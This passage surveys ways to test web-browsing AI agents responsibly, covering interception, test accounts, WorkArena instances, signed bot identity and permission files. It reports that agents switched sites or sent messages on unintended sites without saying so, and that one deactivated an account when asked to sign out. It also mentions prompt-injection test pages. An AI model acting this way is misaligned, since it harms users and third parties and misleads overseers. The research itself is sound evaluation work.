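All requests before the last one are actually sent. The team counted 177,687 other requests of the types that can submit data. About 57% went to advertising and tracking services, and nearly 42% were network challenges or data lookups. The small remainder included logins, changes to carts and checks on form entries. Another 464 contained words such as "checkout" or "payment", but the team found none that completed an irreversible step of the task.

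That audit is useful, but its standard for side effects is narrow. It doesn't count creating a Doodle account, because the account is not the task itself. Each run uses a new email address, so eight models attempting one task can leave a site with eight accounts under the name Alex Green. According to the repository, the software blocks account creation by default, but that is hard to reconcile with the Doodle run or with the judging rules, under which agents are expected to sign up.

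The gap is more serious when the agent goes to the wrong website, because the software looks for a single pattern written for one site. Agents in these tests sometimes switched from Uber Eats to DoorDash or SkipTheDishes without reporting the change, and one replaced a rental application on Zillow with a contact message on viewit.ca, a different rental site. A pattern written for Zillow cannot stop that message, and the paper does not report whether a landlord received it. Testers could reduce this risk by confining the browser to the intended site and the services it depends on.

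An insurance task raises a similar doubt. Qwen 3.5 completed some forty screens on the comparison site Insurify, using a New York postcode because the site had rejected Alex Green's Toronto one. The paper reports that the final request matched the pattern to be blocked and that the page of quotes then loaded, but it doesn't explain how both could happen. If the request went through, Insurify received an enquiry from a fictitious driver.

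The load on servers is easier to defend, because the 1,224 runs come to fewer than nine per site, and for every model the median run sent fewer requests than the median human run. But a low load does not amount to permission, and the paper reports no consent from any site owner. It states that researchers should respect website policies and avoid heavy traffic, and that the benchmark is not intended for bypassing access controls or anti-bot systems. However, the benchmark's judging rules fail an agent that meets a CAPTCHA and does not solve it.

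### Declaring the agent and stopping at barriers

de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, take the opposite approach to barriers. They test shops instead of agents. The idea is to keep the task fixed and see whether a merchant's site lets an automated visitor in, publishes enough to decide a purchase, and leaves evidence of what it offered. They use three access profiles:

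- a simple program that fetches pages, with a name and a link to its operator in every request;
- a browser without a visible window that carries the same declaration and does nothing to hide that it is automated;
- a person's ordinary browser, operated by an AI assistant while the person approves each step.

The two declared profiles obey robots.txt, send about one request a second, and never open a cart, checkout, booking or login page. When they encounter a barrier, they record it and, if identifiable, its vendor. They don't solve the challenge, change identity or retry in another form. A site operator could check most of this in the server logs.

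On 30 September 2026 the team sent both declared profiles to the home pages of 555 merchants that two payment processors publicly name as clients. Both profiles could read 391 of the pages, and neither could read 105 (18.9%). Of those 105 sites, 76 actively refused or challenged both profiles. At the other 29, at least one profile failed for another reason, such as a timeout or a robots.txt rule. The share of sites that neither profile could read ranged from 8% for sports and venue sites to 43% for travel sites, though the sample included only 35 travel sites. For retailers it was 29%.

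Access also depended on the kind of program that made the request. Twenty-five sites served the page to the simple program but refused the browser, and ten did the reverse. A tester who checks access with a simple script therefore cannot assume that the agent's browser will get the same result.

The census does not show that sites refused these visitors for declaring themselves. The team deliberately sent no undeclared requests for comparison, so the same sites might refuse any automated visitor, or anyone on that network in Ontario. Neither profile carried a cryptographic signature, so the census does not cover agents whose identity a site can verify. The sample favours large brands, and the team visited only home pages.

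### What declared visits say about agents

The census shows how much of a declared test would be lost regardless of the agent's ability, though it does not measure ability directly because no agent attempted a task. With one task on each of the 555 sites, the range of possible scores would be at least 19 points wide. For a benchmark of the travel sites alone, the range would be 43 points, too wide to compare most agents.

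The approach can also separate an agent's mistakes from gaps in what a site publishes. In one of four detailed assessments, a resort listed a nightly rate that included a mandatory charge but did not mention tax. An agent with a fixed budget could read the whole page and still not know whether the stay was affordable. The agent should say so, but a benchmark that rewards only completed bookings would score that answer as a failure.

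This problem may be common. In a larger assessment of 330 online shops, only 18 made the full cost clear on their published pages. The others did not, mostly because information about tax was missing. The verdicts came from strict, fixed rules. When an AI model checked a sample of 192 verdicts on prices and terms, it agreed with 62%. Most of the errors went against the shops, so the true number is probably higher than 18. Evolutionairy AI, the company behind the study, has a commercial interest in assessing merchants.

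The third profile, the person's own browser, complicates the contrast with *ClawBench*. Three of the four merchants in the detailed assessments refused the declared profiles at their offer pages, but the person's browser then read all three sites. It sent its usual browser identity, which did not reveal the AI assistant. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues regard this as ordinary browsing with help, but acknowledge that a site may see it differently. The comparison can't isolate the effect of declaring the agent, because the device and the person's involvement also changed.

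Final-request interception doesn't require an agent to hide what it is, so a tester could combine the two methods. Before each run, a declared browser would check whether the site admits it, and the agent would then work under the same declaration. The tester would report blocked tasks separately. The check should happen on the day of the test, because access to the offer page changed at 13 of the 330 shops between two rounds of visits a day apart. Testers would be more honest than they are in current tests, but they would lose more tasks. The agent would also have to go further than the declared profiles did, because it can't book anything without opening a booking page.

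### Test accounts and starting states

Interception doesn't work when the task is to change a setting, because the tester can check the change only after it happens. *WebSP-Eval* (Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the agent make real changes, but only to accounts that the testers created for the purpose. Its 138 tasks on 28 live sites concern security and privacy, for example refusing marketing cookies, hiding a name from public reviews or ending old login sessions.

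Changes an agent makes on a live site persist, so if the first agent turns off email notifications, the second finds them already off. Creating a new account for every run would solve this but takes too much work, so the testers record themselves setting up the account once, using a browser extension that saves each click and several ways of finding the button again. Before an agent starts, a script logs in and replays the recording. It checks whether each switch is already in the desired position, clicks it if not, and confirms the result.

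For a task about ending inactive sessions, the script first logs in from five browsers so that there are sessions to end. For some GitHub tasks, it sets the starting state through the site's official API. The team wrote its own tool for recording clicks because an existing one had failed on pages that rebuild themselves as the user works, such as Grammarly's.

Many of the tasks run twice, once with the relevant switches on and once with them off, which brings the total to 200. Testing both states shows whether an agent changes a setting that is already correct, an error that a single starting state would hide. If the user asks for notifications to be off and they already are, the agent should find the page, check the switch, and leave it alone. The models tended to click it anyway. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed half of the tasks that involved a toggle switch. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, passed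 84.5% of all runs when the instruction included directions to the right page and 82.5% when it did not.

A panel of three models judges the runs by majority vote, and it matched human labels on 95.5% of a sample of 200. This is better evidence of accuracy than the figures for *ClawBench*'s judge, because the sample was nearly balanced between successes and failures, and a panel that marked every run a failure would have matched only 42.5% of the labels.

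The test account also limits the damage when an agent makes a mistake. Gemini 2.5 Flash deactivated a Pinterest account when it was asked to sign out. This could have been a serious loss for a real user, but the testers lost only an account with an invented owner.

An account of this kind protects the agent's user but not other people on the site. A message could still reach a stranger, or a booking could take up a real room, so the account suits tests of private settings and little else. The replay restores only the settings that someone recorded, and the site may store other information about an account used in hundreds of runs. The team also had to exclude sites that require a real phone number, a social security number, biometric checks or a second login step, which rules out banks and other sites where a mistake would matter most.

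These accounts belong to fictitious people, and the sites' operators may not know about the test. Ramesh and colleagues also used tools to avoid bot detection, so their method controls the agent's effects much better than it meets the requirements of permission and honest identification.

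## Test environments supplied by the site owner

Some site operators provide a test copy, test account or test mode and set the rules for using it. This gives testers the permission they lack when they create accounts on a live site without telling its operator. The agent also runs on the operator's real software instead of a replica, and testers have no reason to disguise it.

The main example is WorkArena, a benchmark that researchers at the software company ServiceNow and several Canadian universities built on the company's own platform. Companies use the platform for work such as handling computer faults, ordering equipment and looking up procedures. ServiceNow runs a separate copy, called an instance, for each customer, so it can give testers an instance that no customer depends on.

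### What agents do in WorkArena

Drouin, Gasse and colleagues (2024), in *WorkArena*, wrote 33 basic tasks. By varying the names, values and products in them, they produced 19,912 versions.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Versions | What the script checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter or sort a list | 12 | 6,900 | The list now on the page |
| Fill in a form | 5 | 5,000 | The new record in the database |
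| Order from a catalogue | 9 | 3,550 | The order in the database |
| Read a chart | 4 | 1,862 | Numbers and labels in the answer |
| Use a menu | 2 | 1,600 | The page reached, or the user logged in |
| Search the knowledge base | 1 | 1,000 | The answer, against a list of accepted ones |

Each task also has an "oracle", a script that completes the task by controlling a browser, which proves that the task is possible. After ServiceNow updates the platform, the maintainers also use the oracles to find tasks that the update broke. This is useful because tasks can become outdated, as many of WebVoyager's have.

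The pages have complications that a copy might well leave out. For example, when a user marks an incident as resolved, the field for resolution notes becomes mandatory. Even after basic cleaning, the code for a single page is between 40,000 and 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read).

*WorkArena++* (Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) combines the basic tasks into 341 longer workflows, each in two forms, Level 2 and Level 3, for a total of 682 tasks. In one workflow, the agent has to remove duplicate expense claims. At Level 2, the instruction lists the steps: open the list of expenses, filter it, and delete all but one of the duplicates. At Level 3, the agent is told only that it has a task to complete. It has to read a ticket, find the company's expense rules in the knowledge base, and apply them. In 52 of the workflows, the task is impossible and the agent should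 say so.

### How outsiders get an instance

In 2024, testers opened a free developer account with ServiceNow and requested a personal instance. Under the current instructions, ServiceNow's *WorkArena benchmark for BrowserGym*, they instead apply through a restricted page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Applicants give their name, organisation, professional email address and a short description of their research, tick a box agreeing to the permitted uses, and wait for approval. AI Alliance's *WorkArena*, a 2026 entry in a registry of benchmarks, still points to the free developer instances, so the older route may remain open.

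ServiceNow attaches these conditions to the instances it hands out through Hugging Face:

- Testers may use them for benchmarking, evaluation and research, but not for training, production work or storing sensitive data.
- ServiceNow monitors use, and permanently revokes access for anything outside that scope.
- Testers should avoid excessive automated queries.
- ServiceNow may reset, wipe or withdraw an instance at any time without notice, and it doesn't help with debugging.

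This arrangement meets the permission requirement, and the operator knows who is testing before the first run. However, the terms favour ServiceNow. They set no criteria or deadline for approval, and a study lasting several months could lose its environment halfway through.

Boisvert and colleagues, who designed the benchmark, presented the oracles partly as a way to generate thousands of worked examples for training agents. The ban on training also rules out this use. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) trained a small model on WebArena's sites and used WorkArena only to test it, which would fit the current terms. The model's score on WorkArena's basic tasks rose from 33.3% to 51.5%, although it had not trained on ServiceNow's platform.

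### Resetting an instance

An earlier version of ServiceNow's instructions warned testers to undo any change they made while looking around, because it would persist and affect the benchmark. *WorkArena++* reduced this problem with an installer that gives every instance the same settings, layouts and knowledge articles. The test software also creates a new user account for each task and deletes it afterwards, so if one agent hides a column in a list, the next agent still sees it.

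Separate accounts also make it easier to run many tasks at once. Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues (2024), in *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research*, report that their software can run up to 20 tasks in parallel on a laptop, but only two to four on WebArena, because one task can change the site in ways that disrupt another. But a new account doesn't by itself restore records that all users share, so an agent that deletes the wrong one could still affect a later run unless the test software restores it.

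### Scores on WorkArena

In this table, the figures for GPT-4o and for people come from Boisvert and colleagues, and those for Gemini 3 Pro come from Lù and Reddy. The GPT-5 figures come from *new-results*, a set of leaderboard entries by jaiswala from August 2025.

| Level | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-5 (2025) | Gemini 3 Pro (2026) | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, basic tasks | 42.7% | 79.1% | 79.7% | not tested |
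| Level 2, steps given | 3.0% | 69.4% | 41.6% | 93.9% |
| Level 3, ticket only | 0% | 11.5% | not tested | 93.9% |

The human figures come from 15 volunteers who attempted 98 of the longer tasks between them. Most had little or no experience with ServiceNow and received half an hour of training, so the tasks are not hard for people.

The models' columns are not fully comparable because the testing methods differed. GPT-5 had 30 steps for each basic task instead of the usual 15, and its Level 3 entry also departed from the standard protocol. Lù and Reddy ran 185 Level 2 tasks instead of the standard 235. These differences may partly explain why Gemini 3 Pro scored 28 points lower at Level 2 despite being the newer model. Companies have since released much stronger models, so current agents probably do better than any of these.

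### How far WorkArena resembles other sites

*WorkArena* shows whether an agent can operate one vendor's office software. *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026) objects that WorkArena's applications use ServiceNow's own framework and so are not necessarily representative of current web applications. Models may also know ServiceNow's product unusually well. ServiceNow's *Introducing WorkArena* notes that a language model has probably seen the documentation of the software it operates, which is less likely for a small shop's website.

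The agent logs in as an approved user of a private instance, so its score is weak evidence of how it would cope with a public site's defences. ServiceNow can provide such an instance easily because it already runs a separate one for each customer. An airline's customers all share one stock of seats, so the airline would have to build a separate copy for testing or mark some bookings as fake.

### Precedents in ordinary software

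Payment companies solved a similar problem long before web agents existed. Stripe, which processes card payments for online businesses, has a test mode. A shop's developers connect their checkout to it with special access codes and pay with card numbers that Stripe publishes for testing. One number always produces a successful payment, while others produce a declined card, insufficient funds or a request from the bank for extra confirmation. The shop's pages and code are real, but the card, the bank and the money are simulated.

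Anyone can open a Stripe account and use its test mode, but only a shop can connect its own checkout to it. Live shops decline test card numbers, so an outsider can't use test mode to test an agent on someone else's shop unless the shop opens a test checkout. The agent could then submit the order and the tester would see whether the server accepted it, which the tester can't learn by intercepting the final request.

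Wikipedia separates practice from supervised trials. For practice, the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the encyclopedia, runs a test wiki that anyone can edit. The software, accounts and edits are real, but no reader relies on the articles. The Foundation also installs new software versions there first, so the test wiki can differ from Wikipedia for a few days.

To run a bot on the live English Wikipedia, an operator normally has to apply on a public page and describe what the bot will do and how often it will edit. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of volunteers, can then allow a trial on the live site, usually for a set number of edits or days. Other editors can inspect the results before the group decides. The bot has its own labelled account, which administrators can block if it malfunctions.

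Nothing in such a trial is simulated. It meets the requirements of permission, identification and bounded side effects through rules alone, and an agent could go through the same process. But it works only because any editor can undo a bad edit. Few sites could allow a similar trial for purchases or messages, which are much harder to reverse.

### Shared access rules at WebTrap Park

A test platform for many outside users needs rules for entry and misuse. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WebTrap Park*, describe one at Fudan University with published conditions. It has 1,226 security tasks of three kinds: harmful requests from the user, malicious instructions hidden in a page, and pages designed to deceive. Although Wu and colleagues call the access open, entry is by application:

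1. The developer submits basic information about the agent, and the platform replies by email within 24 hours.
2. If it approves the application, the platform sets up a dedicated environment and sends instructions and a list of tasks.
3. The developer runs the agent on their own machine within a set period. Code in the test pages records relevant clicks and typing, so the developer doesn't need to modify the agent or hand over its logs.
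4. The platform calculates the score and emails it to the developer.

The platform reserves the right to audit unusual activity, such as attempts to tamper with results or extract data. It can slow or suspend a user's access, or disqualify an agent from the public leaderboard.

The pages belong to the testers and run in their own software containers. No commercial site takes part, although Wu and colleagues describe the setting as "live web environments", and an agent's score doesn't show that any shop or bank has agreed to a test. The platform is useful here mainly because site owners could adopt its application process, server-side recording and penalties for their own test environments.

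The scores also need careful interpretation because they give the share of attacks that failed, which may include cases where the agent got stuck before it reached the trap. They ranged from 51.5% to 80.1% across 15 combinations of agent software and model. With GPT-4o as the model, Agent-E scored 77.4% and Skyvern 61.7%, so the agent software matters here too.

### Separate interfaces for agents

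A site owner could also build a separate interface for agents. In *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web*, Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025) propose an "Agentic Web Interface", which would show an agent only the information it needs and offer standard actions, such as sorting a list of products. They want it to be standardised, safe, efficient, cheap to host, easy for developers to maintain and under human control. A queue would limit how many agents use a site at once, and passkeys or biometric checks would distinguish the user from the agent without CAPTCHAs. The paper offers principles and deliberately includes no prototype.

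Lù and colleagues come close to proposing a test mode. They suggest that agents could explore possible routes through a "sandbox version of a website" without overloading the real one, and that the standard should include features for testing and debugging from the start. They don't specify what the sandbox would contain. It would mainly help agents plan, but an operator that built one could also let testers use it.

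Good results on a separate interface would not show that an agent can use the site built for people. An agent that can call a "sort by price" function doesn't have to find the menu, dismiss a pop-up or notice when a click has no effect.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026), a ServiceNow study, tested the same models on 330 tasks adapted from *WorkArena* in three ways. One agent used a browser, another wrote terminal commands that called the platform's programming interface directly, and the third chose from 83 ready-made tools. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.6% of the tasks through the browser, 79.1% through the terminal and 16.1% with the tools.

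The browser and terminal scores look interchangeable, but the agents often passed different tasks. Bechard and colleagues report that the terminal agent solved 55 tasks that the browser agent did not, and the browser agent 51 that the terminal agent did not. These counts match the scores of a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the remaining numbers follow from its success rates:

| | Browser agent passed | Browser agent failed |
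|---|---|---|
| **Terminal agent passed** | 188 | 55 |
| **Terminal agent failed** | 51 | 36 |

The browser agent passed 77% of the tasks the terminal agent passed and 59% of those the terminal agent failed, so success through one interface is weak evidence of success on the same task through the other. Some of the disagreement is due to chance, since two runs of the same agent would also differ on some tasks.

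Other differences have clear causes. A browser agent can log in as another user with two clicks. The terminal agent found what looked like the right address and received a success code, but nothing changed because the function depends on browser cookies. When the task was to order an iPad, the browser agent got lost in the page's embedded frames, while the terminal agent recovered from several errors and placed the order. The third agent had no tool for ordering, so it created a support ticket instead.

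The 16.1% figure is weak evidence of what a well-designed agent interface could achieve, because the tools came from an existing open-source package with many narrow functions. A single general-purpose tool closed nearly all of the gap.

A tester can't correct for the interface by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) compared tools with typed commands that offered the same capabilities. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 with tools and 56.7 with commands. On WebShop, a simulated shop, tools did better, by 64.4 to 59.5. This evidence is indirect because neither interface was a page made for people, but it shows that even the direction of the difference can change with the task.

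### Analysis: what a full test mode would need

The six features below are an inference from these cases and from the problems with copies and live tests, not a published specification.

1. **The production interface.** The test mode should run the same code as the public site, including its pop-ups, embedded frames and awkward date pickers. Testers could check this by running some read-only tasks in both places during the same week.

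2. **Seeded accounts.** The operator would supply invented customers with known orders, settings and messages, and a fresh account for each run. Any emails the agent sends should go to a test inbox, so that no stranger receives them.

3. **Fake payments.** The checkout would use a payment company's test mode, with declined cards and bank confirmations as well as successful payments. The site would process the order as usual but never pass it to a warehouse, restaurant or hotel.

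4. **Reset.** A reset should restore stock, bookings and other shared records as well as the agent's account. Testers should be able to start one themselves, and the operator should give notice before it wipes or withdraws the environment.

5. **Defences that log but do not block.** The site would run its usual bot detection and record each point at which it would have refused the agent, then let the agent continue. In the earlier example of 200 tasks, the 30 blocked ones left the agent's score with full access uncertain by 15 points. If the agent could continue past those blocks, the tester could measure that score directly, along with the score when the defences are active. Detailed logs could help people evade the defences, so the operator might release only a yes or no for each task after the run.

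6. **A version label.** Each result should name the release of the site and of the test data. WorkArena's 2024 instructions, in ServiceNow's *WorkArena benchmark for BrowserGym*, asked for a particular release of the platform, called Utah. When the site changes, the operator could run oracle scripts to find broken tasks and keep the old version available long enough for testers to finish a comparison.

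## Signed identity and published permissions

Few site owners are likely to build a full test mode. It would take less work to publish rules for agents in a file on the site and have agents prove who sent them. A tester could then read the rules, sign the agent's requests and start work without contacting the site owner. The signing standard already has some users, but the formats for rule files are mostly proposals, and none of them includes rules specifically for tests.

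### How Web Bot Auth works

Automated visitors usually identify themselves by a name in the User-Agent header, a line of text sent with each request, but anyone can copy that name. Sites can also check the network address a request comes from, but many agents run on rented cloud machines whose addresses belong to the cloud company, and a dedicated block of addresses is expensive.

Web Bot Auth is a draft internet standard that adds a cryptographic signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current version. The agent's operator creates a private key, which makes signatures, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check them. The process then works as follows:

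1. The operator publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website, in a file called a key directory.
2. The agent signs each request before sending it. The signature has to cover the name of the site it is visiting and the address of the key directory. It also states when the agent made it, when it expires and which key to check it with.
3. The agent sends the request with three extra headers: the signature, a list of what it covers, and the address of the key directory.
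4. The site fetches the public key from that address, unless it already has a recent copy.
5. The site checks the signature against the key. The check fails if the signature has expired or if anyone has altered a part of the request that it covers.
6. The site can also check for reuse. It asks the agent to include a one-time number, called a nonce, and refuses any number it has seen before. The draft leaves this step to the site.

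The result is "verified", "invalid" or "unverified". It is "unverified" when the site can't get the key, for instance because the operator's server is down. A delivery network such as Cloudflare can run these checks for the sites behind it.

A signature that meets only the minimum requirements covers the site's name but not the page or the action, so anyone who intercepts it can reuse it for any request to that site until it expires. The draft recommends a maximum lifetime of 24 hours. The signature also doesn't cover the contents of a submitted form unless the agent adds a digest, a short fingerprint of those contents. Without one, a shop's records would show that a lab's agent had contacted it, but could not prove what the agent had ordered. Testers should therefore sign the action, the page and the contents, and let each signature expire within minutes.

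A valid signature shows that the holder of a key published at a certain address signed the request. It doesn't show that the agent is well behaved or that the site has permitted its visit. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and start again at a new one. A university's address is useful evidence, because only someone who controls the university's website could publish a key there.

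Meunier and Major advise operators to use separate keys and directories for agents that sites should be able to tell apart. A university lab could give its test agent a separate address. A shop could then exclude the agent's visits from its sales statistics, or block the agent without blocking the university's other software.

Tests of a commercial agent are harder to label because the company that runs the agent signs the requests, not the lab. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) raises the general problem that a site sees the intermediary, not the user behind it. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reports that sites can now use a "Hashed User ID" to act on one account behind a shared agent. This could let a site limit a lab's test runs without affecting the company's customers.

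### Status and scope of the standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, approved a working group for Web Bot Auth on 23 October 2025. According to the group's history page, IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the group was supposed to send two finished specifications to the IETF's steering group by 30 April 2026, one for authentication and one for further information about bots. An operational guide was due by 31 August.

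The group adopted its authentication draft on 1 September 2026, according to the document history in IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which can still change substantially. The group was supposed to hand over a finished version four months before it adopted the draft.

Disagreement about the purpose of the work probably contributed to the delay. Twelve days after the group was approved, its chairs dropped the planned presentations of detailed proposals and returned to discussing the problem. According to the meeting's minutes (IETF, 2025), the chairs acknowledged that many people in the room disagreed with the charter. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the wider subject of identifying AI agents was a recurring theme at the IETF's meeting in San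 Francisco.

Some companies are using signatures before the standard is finished. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Muse and one of the company's crawlers began signing requests around 12 October 2026, without an announcement. The bot-detection company DataDome noticed the change. Few of Meta's requests were signed at that point, so a site that admitted only signed agents would currently turn away most of Meta's agent traffic.

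The IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* charter covers AI agents that act for users, but it excludes several things a test might need. The group will not authenticate the user behind an agent, track bots' reputations, or define a vocabulary for what bots intend to do, so an agent has no standard way to declare that its visit is a test. It may add and sign a header describing its purpose, but the site has to know what the header means.

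A companion draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), partly fills this gap. It defines a file in which an operator describes its agent's identity, purpose and expected request rate. A lab could publish one for its test agent, but the file describes the agent as a whole, so it can't distinguish test visits from ordinary use.

### Limits of robots.txt

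Sites that verify an agent's signed identity still need a separate way to state what it may do, and most rely on robots.txt, which dates from 1994. Its rules can name a specific visitor, but they can't distinguish reading a page from pressing a button on it, or specify a purpose or a price. Some crawlers support an extra rule for request rates, but others ignore it.

*terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) cites an audit of 14,000 domains by Longpre and colleagues, who warn that publishers trying to keep out commercial AI training crawlers also block research and archive crawlers, because robots.txt offers no way to distinguish them. The audit also found that sites' robots.txt files often contradicted their terms of service.

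Robots.txt is also a poor guide to how a site will respond. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* compared popular sites' robots.txt rules with their responses to requests sent under the names of three AI page-fetchers. Of the refusals, 88% came from sites whose robots.txt did not disallow the fetcher. Of the sites that did disallow one, 62% served it the page anyway. A tester who relied on robots.txt would therefore meet many unexpected refusals. Serving a page despite a disallow rule doesn't amount to permission, since the site may have expected the fetcher to obey the rule.

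### Rules for clicks and forms

Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose a more detailed file called agent-permissions.json. A permission manifest of this kind states which actions agents may take on a site and on what conditions. It has a required header with the version and date, and three kinds of content:

- **Rules for page elements.** Each rule names an action, such as clicking or submitting a form, and the elements it applies to. It then allows or forbids the action. An allowed action can carry conditions, such as a rate limit, certain hours of the day, or confirmation by a person. One example lets agents click a "Post" button at most ten times an hour.
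- **Guidelines in ordinary language.** These cover behaviour that a rule about buttons can't describe. For instance, an agent that creates an account must add "_bot" to the username, or agents must not send direct messages to users.
- **Links to programming interfaces.** The site can direct agents to an interface that does the same job as its pages.

The software that controls the agent's browser can enforce the rules for page elements. Before each click, it looks up the element in the manifest and blocks the click if a rule forbids it. The guidelines are weaker because the software can only add them to the model's instructions, which the model may not follow. They are also risky, since a hostile site could use them to insert malicious instructions. Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat the manifest as untrusted text.

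In one of their examples, a site might let an accessibility auditor open menus and fill in form fields to check that they work, but not submit anything. The same rules would suit a benchmark that stops before the final request.

Other rules would be awkward for testers. If a rule requires a person's confirmation, an unattended run has to stop there, and the tester should record the task as not permitted instead of failed. The guidelines also change what the model reads, so scores from before and after a site publishes a manifest aren't directly comparable. More seriously, the rules apply to every agent, whatever its purpose. A shop that lets agents press "Buy" presumably expects real orders, so the rule probably doesn't permit testers to place fake ones.

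The proposal is at an early stage. Marro and colleagues have written a Python library that reads and applies manifests, and a tool that crawls a site and turns its owner's plain-language policies into rules. They expect the idea to work better for sites that sell goods or provide information than for sites that depend on advertising. They acknowledge that its impact depends on both site owners and agent developers adopting it, and that nothing stops an agent from ignoring the manifest.

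*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar file, agents.txt, along with headers in which an agent declares its identity, the person it represents and its intent. It also recommends that sites limit agents' request rates instead of blocking them. The paper is a design proposal within a much broader plan to rebuild the web around agents, and it has less bearing on tests than the two more detailed files.

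### Terms by purpose, with receipts

Unlike robots.txt and agent-permissions.json, Chowdhury's terms.txt lets a site owner set conditions by purpose. For each part of the site, the owner can allow, refuse or charge for access for five purposes: search, agent, AI training, archive and research. The sample file, for example, charges $0.002 per request for training on articles and lets archives copy them in full for free. It has no line for research, so an owner who wanted to admit researchers would have to add one.

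The file works with Web Bot Auth. An agent declares its purpose in a header and signs that header with the rest of the request. The site checks the signature, looks up the purpose in its terms, and responds with the page, a price or a refusal. Chowdhury's design is stricter than the IETF draft, because signatures last at most five minutes and the site must reject reused ones.

If the site serves the page, it returns a signed receipt that lists the operator, the declared purpose, the page, the version of the terms and the time. The site adds each receipt to a log in which every entry depends on the one before, so anyone with a copy of the latest entry can detect later changes to earlier entries.

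Chowdhury built a prototype in about 600 lines of JavaScript and measured how much time it adds to a request:

| Request | Time added | Receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check only | 0.20 ms | No |
| Signed search request | 0.34 ms | Yes |
| Agent acting for a subscriber | 0.49 ms | Yes |
| Agent acting for a subscriber, with payment | 0.65 ms | Yes |
| Forged signature, refused | 0.21 ms | No |

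A page that took 100 signed requests to load would need about 34 ms of extra processing at the search rate, which few visitors would notice. The effect on a busy server is larger, since throughput on the single-processor test machine fell from about 15,900 requests a second to between 1,400 and 3,000 for the signed requests it served. The test ran entirely on that machine, without encryption or real visitors, so the results show that the checks take little processing time but do not predict delays on the internet. Chowdhury has published the code but has not yet tested it on a site with real traffic.

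### What a site can enforce

Chowdhury distinguishes between conditions that a site can enforce before it serves a page, conditions it can audit afterwards, and conditions that depend on a contract. The table applies these three categories to a lab testing an agent on a shop that has both kinds of file.

| Condition | How the shop can hold the lab to it |
|---|---|
| Requests carry a recent signature from the lab's key | Enforce: refuse the request |
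| The declared purpose is one the shop allows on that page | Enforce: refuse the request |
| The agent adds at most ten items an hour to a basket | Enforce: count the requests and refuse the eleventh |
| The declared purpose is true | Audit: compare it with what the agent did |
| The agent does not message other customers | Audit: search the message records |
| The lab does not train a model on the pages | Contract only |
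| The lab reports blocked tasks separately | Contract only |

A signed declaration of "research" proves that the lab stated that purpose, but not that the statement is true. If the agent behaves differently, the shop has signed evidence of what the lab declared and can stop admitting the agent. By then, however, the agent may have sent a message or taken the last item in stock, so auditing is a poor safeguard against actions that are hard to undo.

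The last two conditions concern what the lab does after the visit, so checking requests cannot enforce them. Whether a published file can create a binding contract is a separate legal question.

### A university tests an agent on a shop

Suppose a university wants to test three agents on 40 shopping tasks at one online shop. The shop and its rules are invented because the published prototypes don't include a case like this.

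**Preparation.** The lab creates a key pair for the test and publishes the public key on the university's website. It also publishes a description of the project with a contact address.

The test software downloads the shop's two files, terms.txt and agent-permissions.json. The first opens the product pages to signed requests for research. The second allows agents to search, follow links and click "Add to basket" up to ten times an hour. A person must confirm any click on "Place order", and agents must not message sellers.

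An agent has to find the cheapest waterproof jacket in a certain size. It sends the shop a signed request for the jackets page, declaring its purpose as "research". The signature covers the shop's name, the page, the action and the declared purpose. It also includes a one-time number and expires after five minutes.

The shop has no stored key for this agent, so it fetches the key from the university's website. It confirms that the signature matches, has not expired and has not been used before. Research is an allowed purpose for this page, so the shop sends the page and a receipt. The lab saves the receipt with the recording of the run.

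Each run adds one item to a basket, so the whole test needs 120 clicks on the add-to-basket button. The rate limit is ten clicks an hour, after which the lab's software blocks the next click and pauses the run. If the software failed to do this, the shop could return error 429, for too many requests. At ten clicks an hour, the last group of runs can't reach the button until 11 hours after the first. The lab also has to stop the timer during each pause, or the agents will run out of time for reasons unrelated to their ability.

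Nobody is there to confirm an order, so every run ends at the basket. The lab can report whether the agent chose the right jacket, but not whether it could have completed the purchase. To test that, the lab would need a test checkout from the shop.

The lab ends up with a receipt for every page the shop served, which current benchmarks don't provide. In Chowdhury's design, refusals carry different codes for a bad signature, a missing payment and a purpose that the terms forbid. The lab can therefore separate blocked tasks from failed ones without guessing from screenshots, and others can check the receipts against the shop's public key. But this works only if the shop's bot detection follows the files. Detection run by another company may block the agent before the signature reaches the shop's own server.

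### Objections to signed identity

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supports the aim of protecting sites from bots that overload them. But it objects that signed identity would also help sites block anyone they dislike, including competitors, dissidents and people who have not paid. A site could admit only a list of approved bots and charge for a place on it. That would close the web to researchers, archivists and startups that can't afford the fee.

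Meunier and Major's draft does not require anyone to sign requests, and it warns sites that a missing signature is not evidence of bad intent. But it leaves each site free to refuse unsigned requests, and Chowdhury's design includes a setting that does this for chosen pages.

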